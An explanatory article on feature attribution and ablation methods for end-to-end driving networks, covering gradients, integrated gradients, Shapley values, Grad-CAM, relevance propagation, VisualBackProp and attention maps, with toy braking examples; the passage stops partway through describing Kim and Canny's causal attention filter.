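# Feature attribution and ablation in end-to-end driving models: finding which inputs drive steering and speed

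## What a driving model takes in, and what it means for an input to matter

An end-to-end driving model is a neural network that takes in sensor data and outputs a steering angle, a brake command, or a path for the next few seconds. It replaces an older design in which separate programs find the lanes and other road users, predict how those users will move, plan a path and follow it. Engineers can inspect what each of those programs passes to the next, but an end-to-end model gives them less to inspect. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, note that many current models do keep internal maps and object lists, but that training couples all of these to the final plan. A model may therefore place a pedestrian correctly on its internal map without that pedestrian having affected its braking.

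Feature attribution scores each part of the input by how much it contributed to one output. Ablation removes part of the input and measures how the output changes. Recordings of a drive can show that the car braked but not why, and both methods are ways to investigate the reason.

### Inputs and outputs

The usual starting point is PilotNet, which Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues built at the chip maker NVIDIA and described in *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (2016). It had about 250,000 parameters, took one image from a front camera, and produced one number, 1/r, where r is the turning radius in metres. Using the inverse makes the value for driving straight ahead zero instead of infinity. The model had no speed input, no memory and no destination. On a typical drive in New Jersey, it steered by itself about 98% of the time, excluding lane changes and turns from one road to another.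 Attribution is at least simple to pose for such a model, since only the image's pixels can affect the output.

A model that steers from the image alone doesn't know the car's destination. At a fork, the same image may go with a left turn one day and a right turn another, so no function from image to steering can be correct both times. In *End-to-end Driving via Conditional Imitation Learning*, Codevilla, Müller and colleagues (2017) added a route command, such as "turn right at the next intersection", as an input. In simulation, they also added the car's current speed. Their network output acceleration as well as steering. Their first design fed in the command alongside the image, but they observed that the network could ignore it. Their second design used the command to select one of several output branches, so the network could not ignore it.

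Current models take in much more. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes Waymo's public dataset for end-to-end driving, which supplies views from eight cameras, four seconds of past positions with velocity and acceleration, and a command to go straight, left or right. Waymo derives the command from the route the car drove over the following ten seconds, so it carries some information about the future path but none about speed. The policy in *AutoE2E* (2026) receives six camera views, each with seven earlier frames at half-second spacing, plus a larger front image, a detailed map, the selected route drawn as an image, and 6.4 seconds of the car's own motion sampled ten times a second. The camera frames go back only 3.5 seconds, so for the oldest 2.9 seconds of motion the model has no images that could show why the car moved as it did.

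Driving models now mostly output a planned trajectory instead of direct steering. The trajectory is a list of future positions, which a separate controller turns into steering, throttle and brake. Early planners learned to output one trajectory as close as possible to the human one. *Closing the Navigation Compliance Gap in End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (2025) points out that this can produce dangerous in-between paths. If some drivers pass an obstacle on the left and others on the right, the average path goes through it. Many newer models therefore generate or store a set of candidate trajectories and score each one. For example, the small planner in *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues, 2026) takes one front image, 16 past states covering four seconds, and the three-way command. It proposes 50 trajectories of five seconds each, predicts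 the error of each, and picks the one with the lowest predicted error.

Vision-language-action models also take text as input and produce it as output. According to *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026), NVIDIA's Alpamayo takes camera images, ego history and a text prompt, and generates a short chain of reasons for its decision. It then passes its internal state to a second network, which generates the acceleration and curvature values that determine the trajectory.

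### Behaviour cloning, and two ways to test the result

Most of these models learn by behaviour cloning. A person drives, a recorder stores the sensor data and the driver's actions, and training adjusts the network until its outputs match. In the notation of Codevilla and colleagues, training looks for the parameters θ that minimise

Σᵢ ℓ( F(oᵢ, cᵢ; θ), aᵢ )

where oᵢ is the observation at moment i, cᵢ the route command, aᵢ the expert's action, F the network, and ℓ a penalty for the mismatch, such as the squared difference. The formula has no term for the reason behind the action. Suppose that in the training data the light ahead is red exactly when the lead car's brake lights are on. A network that brakes for the light and a network that brakes for the car in front then earn the same loss, and only a test that separates the two cues can tell the networks apart.

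Another well-known weakness of cloning is that the data contain few examples of recovering from mistakes, because a good driver rarely drifts towards the kerb. A small error therefore leads to an unfamiliar view, which leads to a larger error. To counter this, Bojarski and colleagues added images from cameras mounted left and right of centre and paired them with the steering that would return the car to its lane within two seconds.

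Whether a test can expose this depends on whether it is open-loop or closed-loop. Open-loop testing replays a recording and compares the model's prediction with what the human did, so the prediction never moves the car. In closed-loop testing, the model drives, nearly always in a simulator, and meets the results of its own actions. The two can give very different results. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared published results for seven models and found a rank correlation of −0.36 between open-loop distance from the human path and closed-loop driving score. A negative correlation is expected, since lower error should go with a higher score, but with seven models this one is indistinguishable from no relation. An open-loop score built from collision, lane and progress checks correlated much more strongly with the closed-loop score,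 at 0.90 over eight models.

Removing an input and checking one prediction (an open-loop test) takes much less computation than removing it and driving a route (a closed-loop test), but the two can give different pictures of how much the input matters. *Does Visual Information Play a Decisive Role in Vision-Language-Action Model Driving Behavior?* (2026) reports that heavy damage to the images left open-loop trajectory measures fairly stable, while closed-loop safety measures responded more strongly. Someone who ran only the open-loop test would conclude that the camera hardly matters.

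Closed-loop results also need care, because they depend on both the model and its controller. *Comfortably Stuck* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues, 2026) found that the default controller of Bench2Drive, a popular simulator benchmark, sometimes replaces the model's own steering with an angle towards the next route point. In some scenarios this happens in more than half of all frames. When the replacement was switched off on a ten-route subset, the driving score of UniAD, a much-cited planner, fell from 53.42 to 19.76, while the score of VAD, another much-cited planner, stayed at about 52. An ablation of UniAD under the default controller would therefore partly measure how well the controller follows the route.

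### Every attribution needs a number and a comparison

An attribution explains a single number. PilotNet outputs only one, 1/r, so Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues (2017), in *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning*, asked which parts of the image drive it. A trajectory of 20 or 64 points has no such obvious number. It could be the braking in the first second, the sideways offset at the end, or the distance between the trajectories before and after a change to the input. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Attribution Predict Risk?*, use that distance for planners with six cameras. It is a sensible default, but it counts a metre of overrun at a stop line the same as a metre of drift within a wide lane.

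How much an input appears to matter can depend on whether we measure speed or steering. Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, removed one input at a time from Alpamayo-1.5 and measured how far the plan moved along the road, which reflects speed, and across it, which reflects steering. Removing ego history shifted the plan along the road roughly ten times as far as blanking the cameras did, but most of that gap disappeared across the road. A single trajectory distance mixes the two effects, so it can't show this difference.

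The investigator must also choose a baseline for comparison. A network can't run with part of its input missing, so the baseline replaces whatever is removed. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) points out that the baseline must itself be a valid input, so the network can't distinguish "missing" from "really has this value". In driving, this problem is most serious for the ego status, because setting speed to zero gives the model the same speed input as a parked car would.

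With a black baseline for images, dark pixels barely change when replaced, so they score low however important they are, as *Unlearning-based Neural Interpretations* (2024) shows. A person in dark clothes at night could therefore score low even if they affect the model's driving. A blurred baseline avoids the hard black patch, but *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) notes that blurring leaves some of the region's information in the image.

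The same problem occurs with inputs other than images. In *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022) describe a simple linear model in which one input codes a person's sex. If male is coded as 0, the all-zeros baseline gives that input a score of 0; if male is coded as 1, the score becomes −10, although the model and the person are the same. No baseline is neutral in general. The best advice may be to ask, as Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) suggest in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" For a driving model, the most useful answer is often the same scene without the obstacle, which takes more work to produce than a black square.

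### Four questions that sound like one

"Does the red light matter to this model?" can mean at least four things.

A model is sensitive to an input if a small change in that input moves the output. Sensitivity is measured by the gradient, the slope of the chosen scalar with respect to each input value, which describes the model only near the current input. In a planner that picks among 50 candidates, a small change may alter every score without changing which candidate is picked, or it may change the choice from driving on to stopping.

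An input is necessary if removing it changes the output. Yang and colleagues measure necessity as a distance, with larger values meaning more necessary. If ŷ is the trajectory the model predicts from the full input V, and ŷ(V∖S) is the trajectory it predicts without the regions S, then the necessity of S is ‖ŷ(V∖S) − ŷ‖.

An input is sufficient if it is enough on its own to produce the plan. Sufficiency is measured by keeping S, replacing everything else with the baseline, and computing −‖ŷ(S) − ŷ‖. The closer the score is to zero, the better S alone reproduces the plan. Yang and colleagues combine this score with the necessity score because each can mislead. A region may be sufficient but redundant, and removing a region may change the plan only because the remaining image is so odd that any plan would change. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) argues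 that, in general, the two criteria can pick out different features and neither gives a complete account. In *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency*, Watson, Gultchin and colleagues (2021) define sufficiency as the probability of the output given the factor, and necessity as the probability of the factor given the output.

Another question is whether the model represents a fact, meaning that the fact can be read from its internal activations. Finding the information there does not show that the model uses it. Cercola and colleagues used Alpamayo's visual activations to distinguish simulated scenes with a stationary obstacle from scenes without one, and did so almost perfectly (0.998 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). In the scenes with the obstacle, 58.1% of the planned trajectories still ran into the space it occupied.

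### One brake, two cues

A toy model shows how far the answers can part. Let braking be

b = min(1, r + l)

where r = 1 if the traffic light is red, l = 1 if the lead car's brake lights are on, and both are 0 otherwise. Full braking is 1. Shrikumar and colleagues use a small network with the same shape to show where common attribution methods fail.

The car approaches a red light behind a braking car, so r = l = 1. The sum is 2, well above the cap, so nudging either cue leaves b at 1 and both gradients are 0. Removing the red light gives b = min(1, 0 + 1) = 1, and removing the brake lights also gives 1, because either cue alone is enough for full braking. Neither cue matters by the test of sensitivity or by the test of removing one input at a time, yet removing both takes b from 1 to 0. Real networks often have flat regions like this one. The planner of Gagvani and colleagues squashes its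 acceleration output so that it can't exceed 8 m/s², and near that limit the slope shrinks towards zero. For this reason, some saliency methods, including integrated gradients, add up slopes along a path from the baseline.

Shapley values deal with the redundancy by trying every combination. They come from game theory, and Chen and colleagues explain them with a company. Let v(S) be the profit when the set of employees S turns up for work. An employee's Shapley value is the average rise in profit when that employee joins, taken over all the groups there are to join:

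φᵢ = Σ over S ⊆ D∖{i} of [ |S|! (|D| − |S| − 1)! / |D|! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

D is the full set of employees, and |S| is the number of employees in S. The fraction weights each group so that every order of arrival counts equally. For a driving model, the employees are the inputs, and v(S) is the chosen scalar when the inputs in S keep their real values and the rest are set to the baseline. v(S) measures how far the inputs in S suffice on their own, so Watson and colleagues describe an input's Shapley value as its average contribution to sufficiency.

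With a baseline of 0 for both cues, adding the light first raises b from 0 to 1, and adding the brake lights then changes nothing. In the reverse order, the brake lights get credit for the whole change and the light gets none. Averaged over the two orders, each cue gets a credit of one half, and the two credits add up to the whole change in b.

Testing every subset of n inputs takes 2ⁿ runs of the model. That is a practical 16 runs for four channels (cameras, ego history, route command, map), but over a billion for 30 image regions, so investigators have to sample subsets or search among them.

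Shapley values also depend on the two earlier choices, which output to explain and which baseline to use. If we explain the sum r + l before the cap instead of b, each cue scores 1. If we keep b but use the dataset mean as the baseline, and each cue is present half the time, removing both cues leaves b = min(1, 0.5 + 0.5) = 1. No combination of cues then changes b, so both Shapley values are 0. Users often cite a theorem that Shapley values are the only scores that satisfy certain fairness conditions. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, argue that this uniqueness means little because there are many ways to turn a model into a game, and they give very different results.

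Even with the baseline fixed at 0, an average hides what a safety engineer would most want to know. The table compares the original rule with two others, all with r = l = 1.

| Braking rule | Gradient for each cue | b with one cue removed | b with both removed | Shapley value of each cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| min(1, r + l) | 0 | 1 | 0 | ½ |
| (r + l) / 2 | ½ | ½ | 0 | ½ |
| r × l | 1 | 0 | 0 | ½ |

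The three cars have identical Shapley values, but if glare hides the traffic light, the first brakes fully, the second brakes half as hard as it should, and the third doesn't brake at all.

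## Saliency maps computed backwards through the network

Even a small camera image has thousands of pixels, too many to test every combination. Backward methods start from one output number and work back through the layers of the network until every pixel has a score. Drawing these scores over the image produces a saliency map.

Saliency maps computed backwards through the network are attractive mainly because they are fast. *Can Attribution Predict Planning Errors?* (2026) found that scores from a search over image regions help to predict collisions, but each search runs the planner too many times to warn a moving car in time. The paper suggests gradient-based methods as a possible faster alternative.

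### The plain gradient

Let y be the output number and xᵢ the value of pixel i. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, drew maps for image classifiers that score each pixel by how steeply the output changes with it:

Mᵢ = |∂y/∂xᵢ|

The network runs forward once and stores the activations of every layer. A backward pass then applies the chain rule one layer at a time, from y back to the pixels. One backward pass gives the derivative of y with respect to every pixel. Training uses the same procedure to adjust the weights, so any deep-learning library can do it.

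*A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (2020) reported no notable use of gradients in the field, although there had been small attempts. *Self-Driving Car Steering Angle Prediction Based on Image Recognition* (2019) trained NVIDIA's steering network with light, moderate and heavy augmentation, meaning artificial changes to the training images. The saliency map for light augmentation highlighted lane markers, and the map for moderate augmentation highlighted more of them but was noisier. The map for heavy augmentation was almost blank, which the paper attributed to that model's poor performance. But a good model can also produce a blank map if small changes to the current image barely affect its output. In a second network, which processed video, the salient areas changed from frame to frame. The paper interpreted this as a sign that changes between frames matter, but unstable gradients would produce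 the same pattern.

### Integrated gradients

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) starts with flat regions, such as the one where r + l exceeds 1 in the braking rule min(1, r + l).

Their remedy is to add up the slopes along the straight line from a baseline x′ to the real input x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here F is the output as a function of the whole input, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real input.

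In the braking example, with a baseline of 0 for both cues, r and l both equal α along the line, so r + l = 2α. Braking rises until α reaches ½, with a slope of 1 for each cue. After that, braking is capped and the slope is 0. Integrating the slope over α gives each cue a score of ½. The two scores sum to 1, the total change in braking. The scores always sum to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness.

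A computer approximates the integral by averaging over evenly spaced points. With five points, two fall on the rising part, so each cue scores 0.4 and the total is 0.8 instead of 1. With 25 points, the total is 0.96. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend routinely comparing the total with its exact value, and found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the error within 5%.

Integrated gradients and Shapley values agree here, but not always. For example, a planner might drive at the lower of two speeds, the 10 m/s that the gap ahead allows and the 30 m/s that the speed limit allows. The gap is the tighter limit at every point on the straight line from a baseline of 0, so integrated gradients attributes the full 10 m/s to the gap. Shapley values attribute 5 m/s to each limit. Sundararajan and colleagues, who give the same example with plain numbers instead of speeds, consider the choice between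 them somewhat subjective. The first answer is more useful to an engineer asking why the car is slow, because raising the speed limit would not change the car's speed.

Like Shapley values, integrated gradients gives each cue ½ under both the averaging rule (r + l)/2 and the product rule r × l, so it can't distinguish the three braking rules.

For camera images, the straight line from a black baseline passes through dimmed copies of the scene, so a map for a street at noon includes slopes from images that resemble dusk, when the model may drive differently. Letzgus, Wagner and colleagues (2021), in *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models*, warn more generally that the method explores only a small part of the input space and may miss important parts of the decision.

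Sundararajan and colleagues defended integrated gradients with axioms because they could not find an experiment that distinguishes a bad attribution method from a badly behaved model or an unnatural test image. They argued that only path-based methods satisfy a certain set of axioms, and that the straight line is the only single path that always treats interchangeable inputs alike. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, report that later work found counterexamples to the uniqueness claims, and offer four repaired versions. Even the repaired theorems only cover how to divide a number among the inputs once someone has chosen the output and the baseline, so an engineer must still judge whether a black image is a sensible baseline for a street at night.

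### Grad-CAM on a steering output

Maps made of single pixels are often speckled and hard to read. Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, designed for image classifiers, works on a coarser grid. A convolutional network slides small filters across the image, and each filter in the last such layer produces a feature map, a grid of values for where one learned pattern appears. Let Aᵏᵢⱼ be the value of feature map k in cell (i, j), and Z the number of cells. Grad-CAM gives each feature map a weight, its average slope, and adds up the weighted maps:

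wₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

L = max(0, Σₖ wₖAᵏ)

Stretching L to the size of the image gives the heat map. The output y can be any differentiable number, including a steering angle. *Semantic Label Reduction Techniques for Autonomous Driving* (2019) traced gradients back this way and matched the bright regions to object labels, which in its examples included road lines, vehicles, fences and the edge of the pavement.

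Two problems that can go unnoticed in a classifier matter for steering. The first is the max(0, ·), which removes every region with a negative total. This makes sense for the class "cat", where negative regions probably belong to some other object, but in steering a negative value may mean left, in which case the map loses every region that pushes the car left. Keeping the sign fixes this. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) keeps it for networks that rate how authentic an image looks, so that red marks the regions that raise the rating.

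Averaging the slopes is a bigger problem. Suppose one feature map detects lane lines, with a value of 1 at each line. The left line steers the car right and the right line steers it left, so y = A_left − A_right = 0 and the car drives straight. The slopes are +1 and −1, which average to 0, so the feature map gets a weight of 0. Neither line appears in the heat map, although moving either one would turn the car.

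*Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (2020) proposes multiplying slope and activation cell by cell, without averaging the slopes first. That gives +1 at the left line and −1 at the right, which is correct. The cancellation can't happen in networks that average each feature map over the whole image before a single output layer, because every cell in a map then has the same slope. PilotNet has three fully connected layers after its convolutions, so its slopes can differ from cell to cell.

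Grad-CAM maps can also be too coarse. NVIDIA's engineers described a steering network, similar to PilotNet, that takes images 640 pixels wide and 135 high and has a last convolutional layer with a single row of 17 cells. A Grad-CAM map from that layer can show whether something is on the left or right, but it can't separate a distant car from the road in front of it. Earlier layers have finer grids, but Selvaraju and colleagues found that maps from shallower layers were much worse at singling out the target object.

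Chalom (2024), in *The Application of Attribution Methods to Explain an End-To-End Model*, used Grad-CAM to compare six steering networks. Chalom combined the heat maps with labelled images to total the activation on each kind of object, rather than inspecting maps individually, and tracked these totals through training. By this measure, three of the six networks learned meaningful context. Two deliberately simple networks had totals close to zero, and both did well on the training data but poorly on other data. This agreement between the maps and the driving results is encouraging, but a low total is still ambiguous because cancellation, like that of the two lane lines, could also produce one.

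### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation, from Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, treats the output as a quantity to share out. The last layer starts with relevance equal to y. Each unit k then divides its relevance Rₖ among the units j below it, in proportion to what each contributed:

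Rⱼ = Σₖ (zⱼₖ / Σⱼ′ zⱼ′ₖ) Rₖ, with zⱼₖ = aⱼwⱼₖ

where aⱼ is the activation of unit j and wⱼₖ the weight of its connection to unit k. One forward and one backward pass are enough. According to Letzgus and colleagues, this basic rule typically gives noisy maps, equivalent to multiplying each input by its gradient. Variants that put extra weight on positive connections are steadier and come closer to Shapley values.

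The result can depend on how someone happened to build the network. Here are two networks that compute the same braking rule for all cue values between 0 and 1:

A: b = 1 − max(0, 1 − r − l)

B: b = max(0, r + l) − max(0, r + l − 1)

When both cues are 1, the only hidden unit in network A outputs 0, so no relevance can pass through it and both cues score 0. In network B, the hidden units output 2 and 1 and receive relevance of 2 and −1. If the rule ignores constants such as the −1 inside the second unit, each unit splits its relevance equally between the cues, and each cue scores 1 − ½ = ½. If the rule counts the constants, both cues score 0 in network B as well.

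Sundararajan and colleagues make the same objection with a similar pair of networks. Two cars that always brake identically should get the same explanation. Integrated gradients assigns ½ to each cue in both networks, because it depends only on the function the networks compute.

### VisualBackProp

NVIDIA's engineers knew of gradients and relevance propagation when they built a tool for their own steering networks, but they wanted something fast enough to run in the test car. Bojarski, Choromanska and colleagues (2016), in *VisualBackProp*, describe a method that needs less computation than a single forward pass. It works as follows:

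1. Run the network on an image and keep the feature maps of every convolutional layer, after negative values have become zero.
2. Average the feature maps within each layer, which leaves one map per layer.
3. Scale the deepest averaged map up to the size of the one before it. The scaling uses the filter size and stride of the deeper layer, but with every weight set to 1.
4. Multiply the enlarged map, cell by cell, by the averaged map of the shallower layer.
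5. Scale up the product and multiply again, layer by layer, until the map is as large as the input image. Then rescale its values to run from 0 to 1.

As a one-dimensional example, let the deep map be (0, 2) and the shallow map (1, 3, 0, 4). Doubling the width of the deep map gives (0, 0, 2, 2), and multiplying this by the shallow map element by element gives (0, 0, 0, 8). The shallow map's response of 3 disappears because the deep map is 0 there. The result keeps the sharp outlines from the shallow layers, but only in regions where the deep layers respond.

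None of these steps uses the steering output, because the method stops at the last convolutional layer, before the fully connected layers that turn features into a steering angle. If the sign of every weight and constant in the final layer were reversed, the car would steer left wherever it used to steer right, but the map would be identical. If those weights were zero, the steering would never change, but the map would still highlight the lane markings.

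The theory in the paper also measures a pixel's contribution only to the last convolutional layer, not to steering. Bojarski and colleagues define this contribution by multiplying the connection weights along each path from the pixel to that layer, with corrections for the constants, and summing over all the paths. They prove that VisualBackProp computes a similar sum with activations in place of the weights. They also describe a slower version that computes the exact contribution to that layer, and saw no visible difference between the two in their experiments.

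The map can show where the network's features respond strongly at every depth. This is some evidence of what the network has learned to detect, because the human steering angle was its only training signal. In the paper's example, the map came to concentrate on lane markings over 32 rounds of training. The next section covers randomisation tests, which check how much of a plausible map comes from training.

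Bojarski and colleagues go further when they explain errors. In one test image, the network's steering-wheel angle was wrong by 68.64 degrees, and the map highlighted objects beside the road. They conclude that the network made the error because it detected the wrong features, and they link this to a shortage of sharp turns in the training data. The explanation is plausible, but the map would look the same if the fully connected layers had computed the wrong angle from good features.

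Good driving does not guarantee a readable map. *Guiding Attention in End-to-End Driving Models* (2024) reports that activation maps from CIL++, a later camera-only model, were "far from human-readable" even when the model drove perfectly.

### The PilotNet shift test

A year later, Bojarski, Yeres and colleagues at NVIDIA applied the same kind of map to PilotNet, then tested whether the highlighted regions controlled the steering (*Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers*, 2017).

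They split each image into a salient part and a background. The salient part contained every pixel where the map exceeded a threshold, plus a 30-pixel margin, a width they chose by trial. They then shifted the salient part, the background or the whole image sideways and recorded PilotNet's steering for shifts of different sizes.

Shifting the salient part of the image changed the steering in proportion to the shift, and by nearly as much as shifting the whole image did. Shifting the background had a much smaller effect. Bojarski and colleagues concluded that their method finds the most important regions for steering, and *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* later cited the result as confirmation that the regions are relevant.

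The result does support a causal claim about the salient part as a whole. Moving part of an image leaves unnatural seams that might disturb the network, but shifting the background leaves seams in the same places and had little effect, so the seams alone can't explain the result.

The test is weaker evidence for the saliency map itself. A 30-pixel margin turns one isolated salient pixel into a patch about 61 pixels across, and the paper doesn't report how much of the image the salient part covered. It also doesn't compare the salient part with equally large regions chosen some other way, so a fixed patch over the road ahead might have passed the same test.

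The test also measured a response that PilotNet had been trained to give, because a sideways shift looks much like the off-centre views added to its training data. The test therefore suits lane keeping well but is less informative about anything else. It also can't show which salient objects mattered, because they all moved together. The paper's claims that PilotNet learned to recognise bushes at the roadside and an unfamiliar construction vehicle rest on the maps alone.

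PilotNet is tiny by current standards, but the experiment is still useful history because it checked a heat map against the car's actual output, which many later papers with far larger models have not done.

### Which number to explain

Every gradient formula above needs a single output y. For a classifier, the score for a class such as "cat" is an easy choice, and it has a natural threshold where the answer changes. Letzgus and colleagues advise against applying classifier methods unchanged to models that output quantities, because a quantity has no such threshold and the user must supply a reference value.

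Suppose a car brakes at the larger of two required decelerations, 5 m/s² for a red light and 3 m/s² for the car ahead. To explain why it brakes at 5 instead of 0, Shapley values credit the light with 3.5 and the car ahead with 1.5. But only the light explains why it brakes at 5 instead of 4, because the car ahead requires only 3. Letzgus and colleagues illustrate this with two bidders at an auction. Subtracting 4 from the output doesn't change the gradients, so to answer the second question with integrated gradients, an engineer needs a baseline scene in which the model brakes at 4 m/s².

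Steering output is signed, and on a straight road it is close to zero. A value near zero can mean that nothing in the image matters, or that strong leftward and rightward contributions cancel out. A signed map can show the difference. Squaring the output to remove the sign makes the problem worse, because the derivative of y² with respect to xᵢ is 2y × ∂y/∂xᵢ, so the map fades to zero when y is near zero.

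Many heat maps rescale their values to fill the colour range, so the map for a negligible correction on a straight road looks as vivid as the map for a sharp turn. Without rescaling, integrated gradients scores keep the unit of the model's output. If the output y is 1/r, where r is the turning radius, a score of 0.004 per metre for a lane marking means that the marking accounts for the curvature of a bend with a 250-metre radius.

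Each saliency map explains a single output number, but a trajectory consists of many. *TuringPAI* (2026), from the Chinese carmaker XPeng, describes a planner that outputs 72 points over six seconds. Each point has two coordinates, so there are 144 numbers and 144 possible maps. Adding up all the coordinates gives a single map, but it mostly shows what affects speed, because a car at 15 m/s travels 90 metres in six seconds and moves sideways by only a few metres when it changes lane.

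The distance between the trajectories before and after a change is a good measure when removing inputs, but it is no use for plain gradients. At the unchanged image the distance is zero, its minimum, so the gradient of the squared distance is zero for every pixel. It is usually better to draw two maps, one for progress along the road and one for sideways position, each at a moment that matters for the manoeuvre. Keeping the maps separate makes sense given the earlier finding that ego history affects Alpamayo's speed much more than its steering.

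*TuringPAI* applies integrated gradients to its planned trajectory across seven cameras, to check whether a version of the model with compressed image data still relies on the same cues. In a left turn by day, the maps for both versions highlight the car ahead, a cyclist and a pedestrian near the crossing. In a left turn at night, both maps highlight the traffic signal and parts of the car in front. The compressed version's map also highlights a road user at the front left who is less apparent in the other map, which the paper says may be an additional cue. The paper doesn't specify the baseline. It also doesn't explain how it reduced the trajectory's 72 points to one number, so a reader can't tell whether the cyclist affected the car's speed or its path.

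Saliency maps for the same model can differ greatly depending on which output they are computed for. *Multi-task Learning with Attention for End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (2021) drew Grad-CAM maps for models that both drive and report the state of traffic lights. Maps for the driving controls covered the centre line, the edge of the road and leading vehicles. Maps for the traffic-light output covered the light, though for the paper's own model they missed the red lamp. A map for the traffic-light output is not evidence that the light affects braking. *Planning-Aligned Pretraining of BEV Representations with Sparse Action-Conditioned Targets* (2026) guards against this mistake by drawing separate maps for planning, object detection, motion prediction and other outputs of the same model.

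Some researchers now train a network to produce the scores directly. *Learning to Explain While Planning* (2026) freezes a finished planner and adds a small module with six branches, which learns to reproduce scores computed from the planner's gradients. Its training doesn't use the risks that later arise when the planner drives in simulation, so even a well-trained module will reproduce any errors in the gradients.

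### "Keep going" and other absences

When a car keeps the same speed because no pedestrian is crossing and no light is red, a saliency map may have nothing in the image to highlight. A planner that compares candidate trajectories provides a usable quantity to differentiate, the score for continuing minus the score for stopping, but the gradient still describes only the pixels that are present.

Some planners have this difficulty built into their outputs. They rate each candidate with separate scoring heads, small networks each covering one requirement, such as avoiding collisions or obeying traffic lights. A high score means that the head detected no violation. Motzkus and Bernhard (2026) note in *Driving the Wrong Way* that the traffic-light head in one such planner scores highest when there is no traffic light.

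A simplified head shows why backward methods struggle with this. Let the score be

s = 1 − max(0, e)

where e is the evidence that a trajectory runs a red light, and e is negative when the scene has no light. The score is then 1 and its slope is 0 for every pixel. Integrated gradients from a black image, which has no light either, gives scores that sum to 1 − 1 = 0. Relevance propagation starts with a full score of 1 to share out, but the constant in the formula accounts for all of it. In a larger network, a rule that ignores constants may place that relevance on whatever features happen to be active, such as trees or buildings, and produce a confident-looking map of irrelevant things.

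Explaining the violation, 1 − s, instead of the score only reverses the sign of each gradient. Choosing a different trajectory helps more. At a red light, an engineer can explain the low score of a candidate that crosses the stop line, where e is positive and the slope is no longer flat. If the road is empty and every candidate is legal, no candidate has a low score to explain, so the engineer has to change the scene.

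## Attention maps, and the tests a heat map must pass

Many driving networks have attention layers, which give each part of the input a weight as the network runs. Drawing these weights over the camera image produces a heat map without a backward pass. The weights describe only one intermediate step, and an input's effect on the output also depends on every later step. The heat map alone therefore may not explain what the car reacted to, though developers often present it as an explanation.

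### How a large weight can go with a small effect

Cultrera, Seidenari and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Autonomous Driving by Learning End-to-End Visual Attention*, built a steering network for CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. It covers the camera image with 48 overlapping boxes and extracts a feature vector rᵢ from each. A layer that takes in all 48 vectors gives each box a score eᵢ, and a softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

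αᵢ = exp(eᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(eⱼ)

The network then computes the weighted sum Σᵢ αᵢrᵢ, and later layers turn that sum into a steering angle. Each route command has its own attention layer.

Cultrera and colleagues treat the attention weights as showing what guides a prediction, but they did not test this by masking heavily weighted boxes. They report that the network completed 84% of test episodes, compared with 69% for a version without attention or the boxes. So the design helps the car drive, but this result does not show whether the weights explain a particular turn.

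This example has three regions. For brevity, one number represents each region's feature vector, namely the steering that region would produce at full weight.

| Region | Attention weight | Value | Contribution to steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trees | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.007 |
| Lane line | 0.20 | 2.00 | 0.400 |
| Parked car | 0.10 | −1.00 | −0.100 |

The trees would be the brightest part of the heat map, yet setting their value to zero changes the steering output only from 0.307 to 0.300.

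If we delete the trees before the softmax, however, the other two weights have to add up to 1, so they grow to 0.667 and 0.333. The output becomes 1.333 − 0.333 = 1.0, more than three times as large. The trees contribute almost nothing themselves, but they take up weight that would otherwise go to the lane line, so whether they matter depends on how we remove them.

Transformers, which many recent driving models use, make attention maps harder still to interpret. A transformer represents each image patch or object as a vector called a token. An attention weight sets how much of one token's value vector goes into another token, but does not measure that vector's size. Residual connections also carry each token's contents around the attention layer. Finally, earlier layers may move information about a car into a token that began as a patch of sky, and a last-layer map would then highlight the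 sky even though the information is about the car.

### Kim and Canny's causal filter

In *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention*, Kim and Canny (2017) recognized early on that attention maps contain spurious regions and built a step to remove them. Their network uses five convolutional layers, like PilotNet's, to turn each image into a 10 × 20 grid with a feature vector at each location. A recurrent layer, which carries a memory from frame to frame, weights the 200 locations and predicts the inverse turning radius, 1/r.

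The filter then works on the finished network:

1. Enlarge the attention map to the size of the image and smooth it.
2. Scatter 500 random points over the image, with more points where attention is higher. Time serves as a third dimension, so that a group of points can persist across frames.
3. Group the points with a clustering algorithm that finds dense patches and discards stragglers. Each group is an attention "blob".
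4. Draw the tightest convex outline around each blob, set every pixel inside it to zero, and run the network again.
5. Keep the blob on the map if masking it has an effect, and delete it otherwise.

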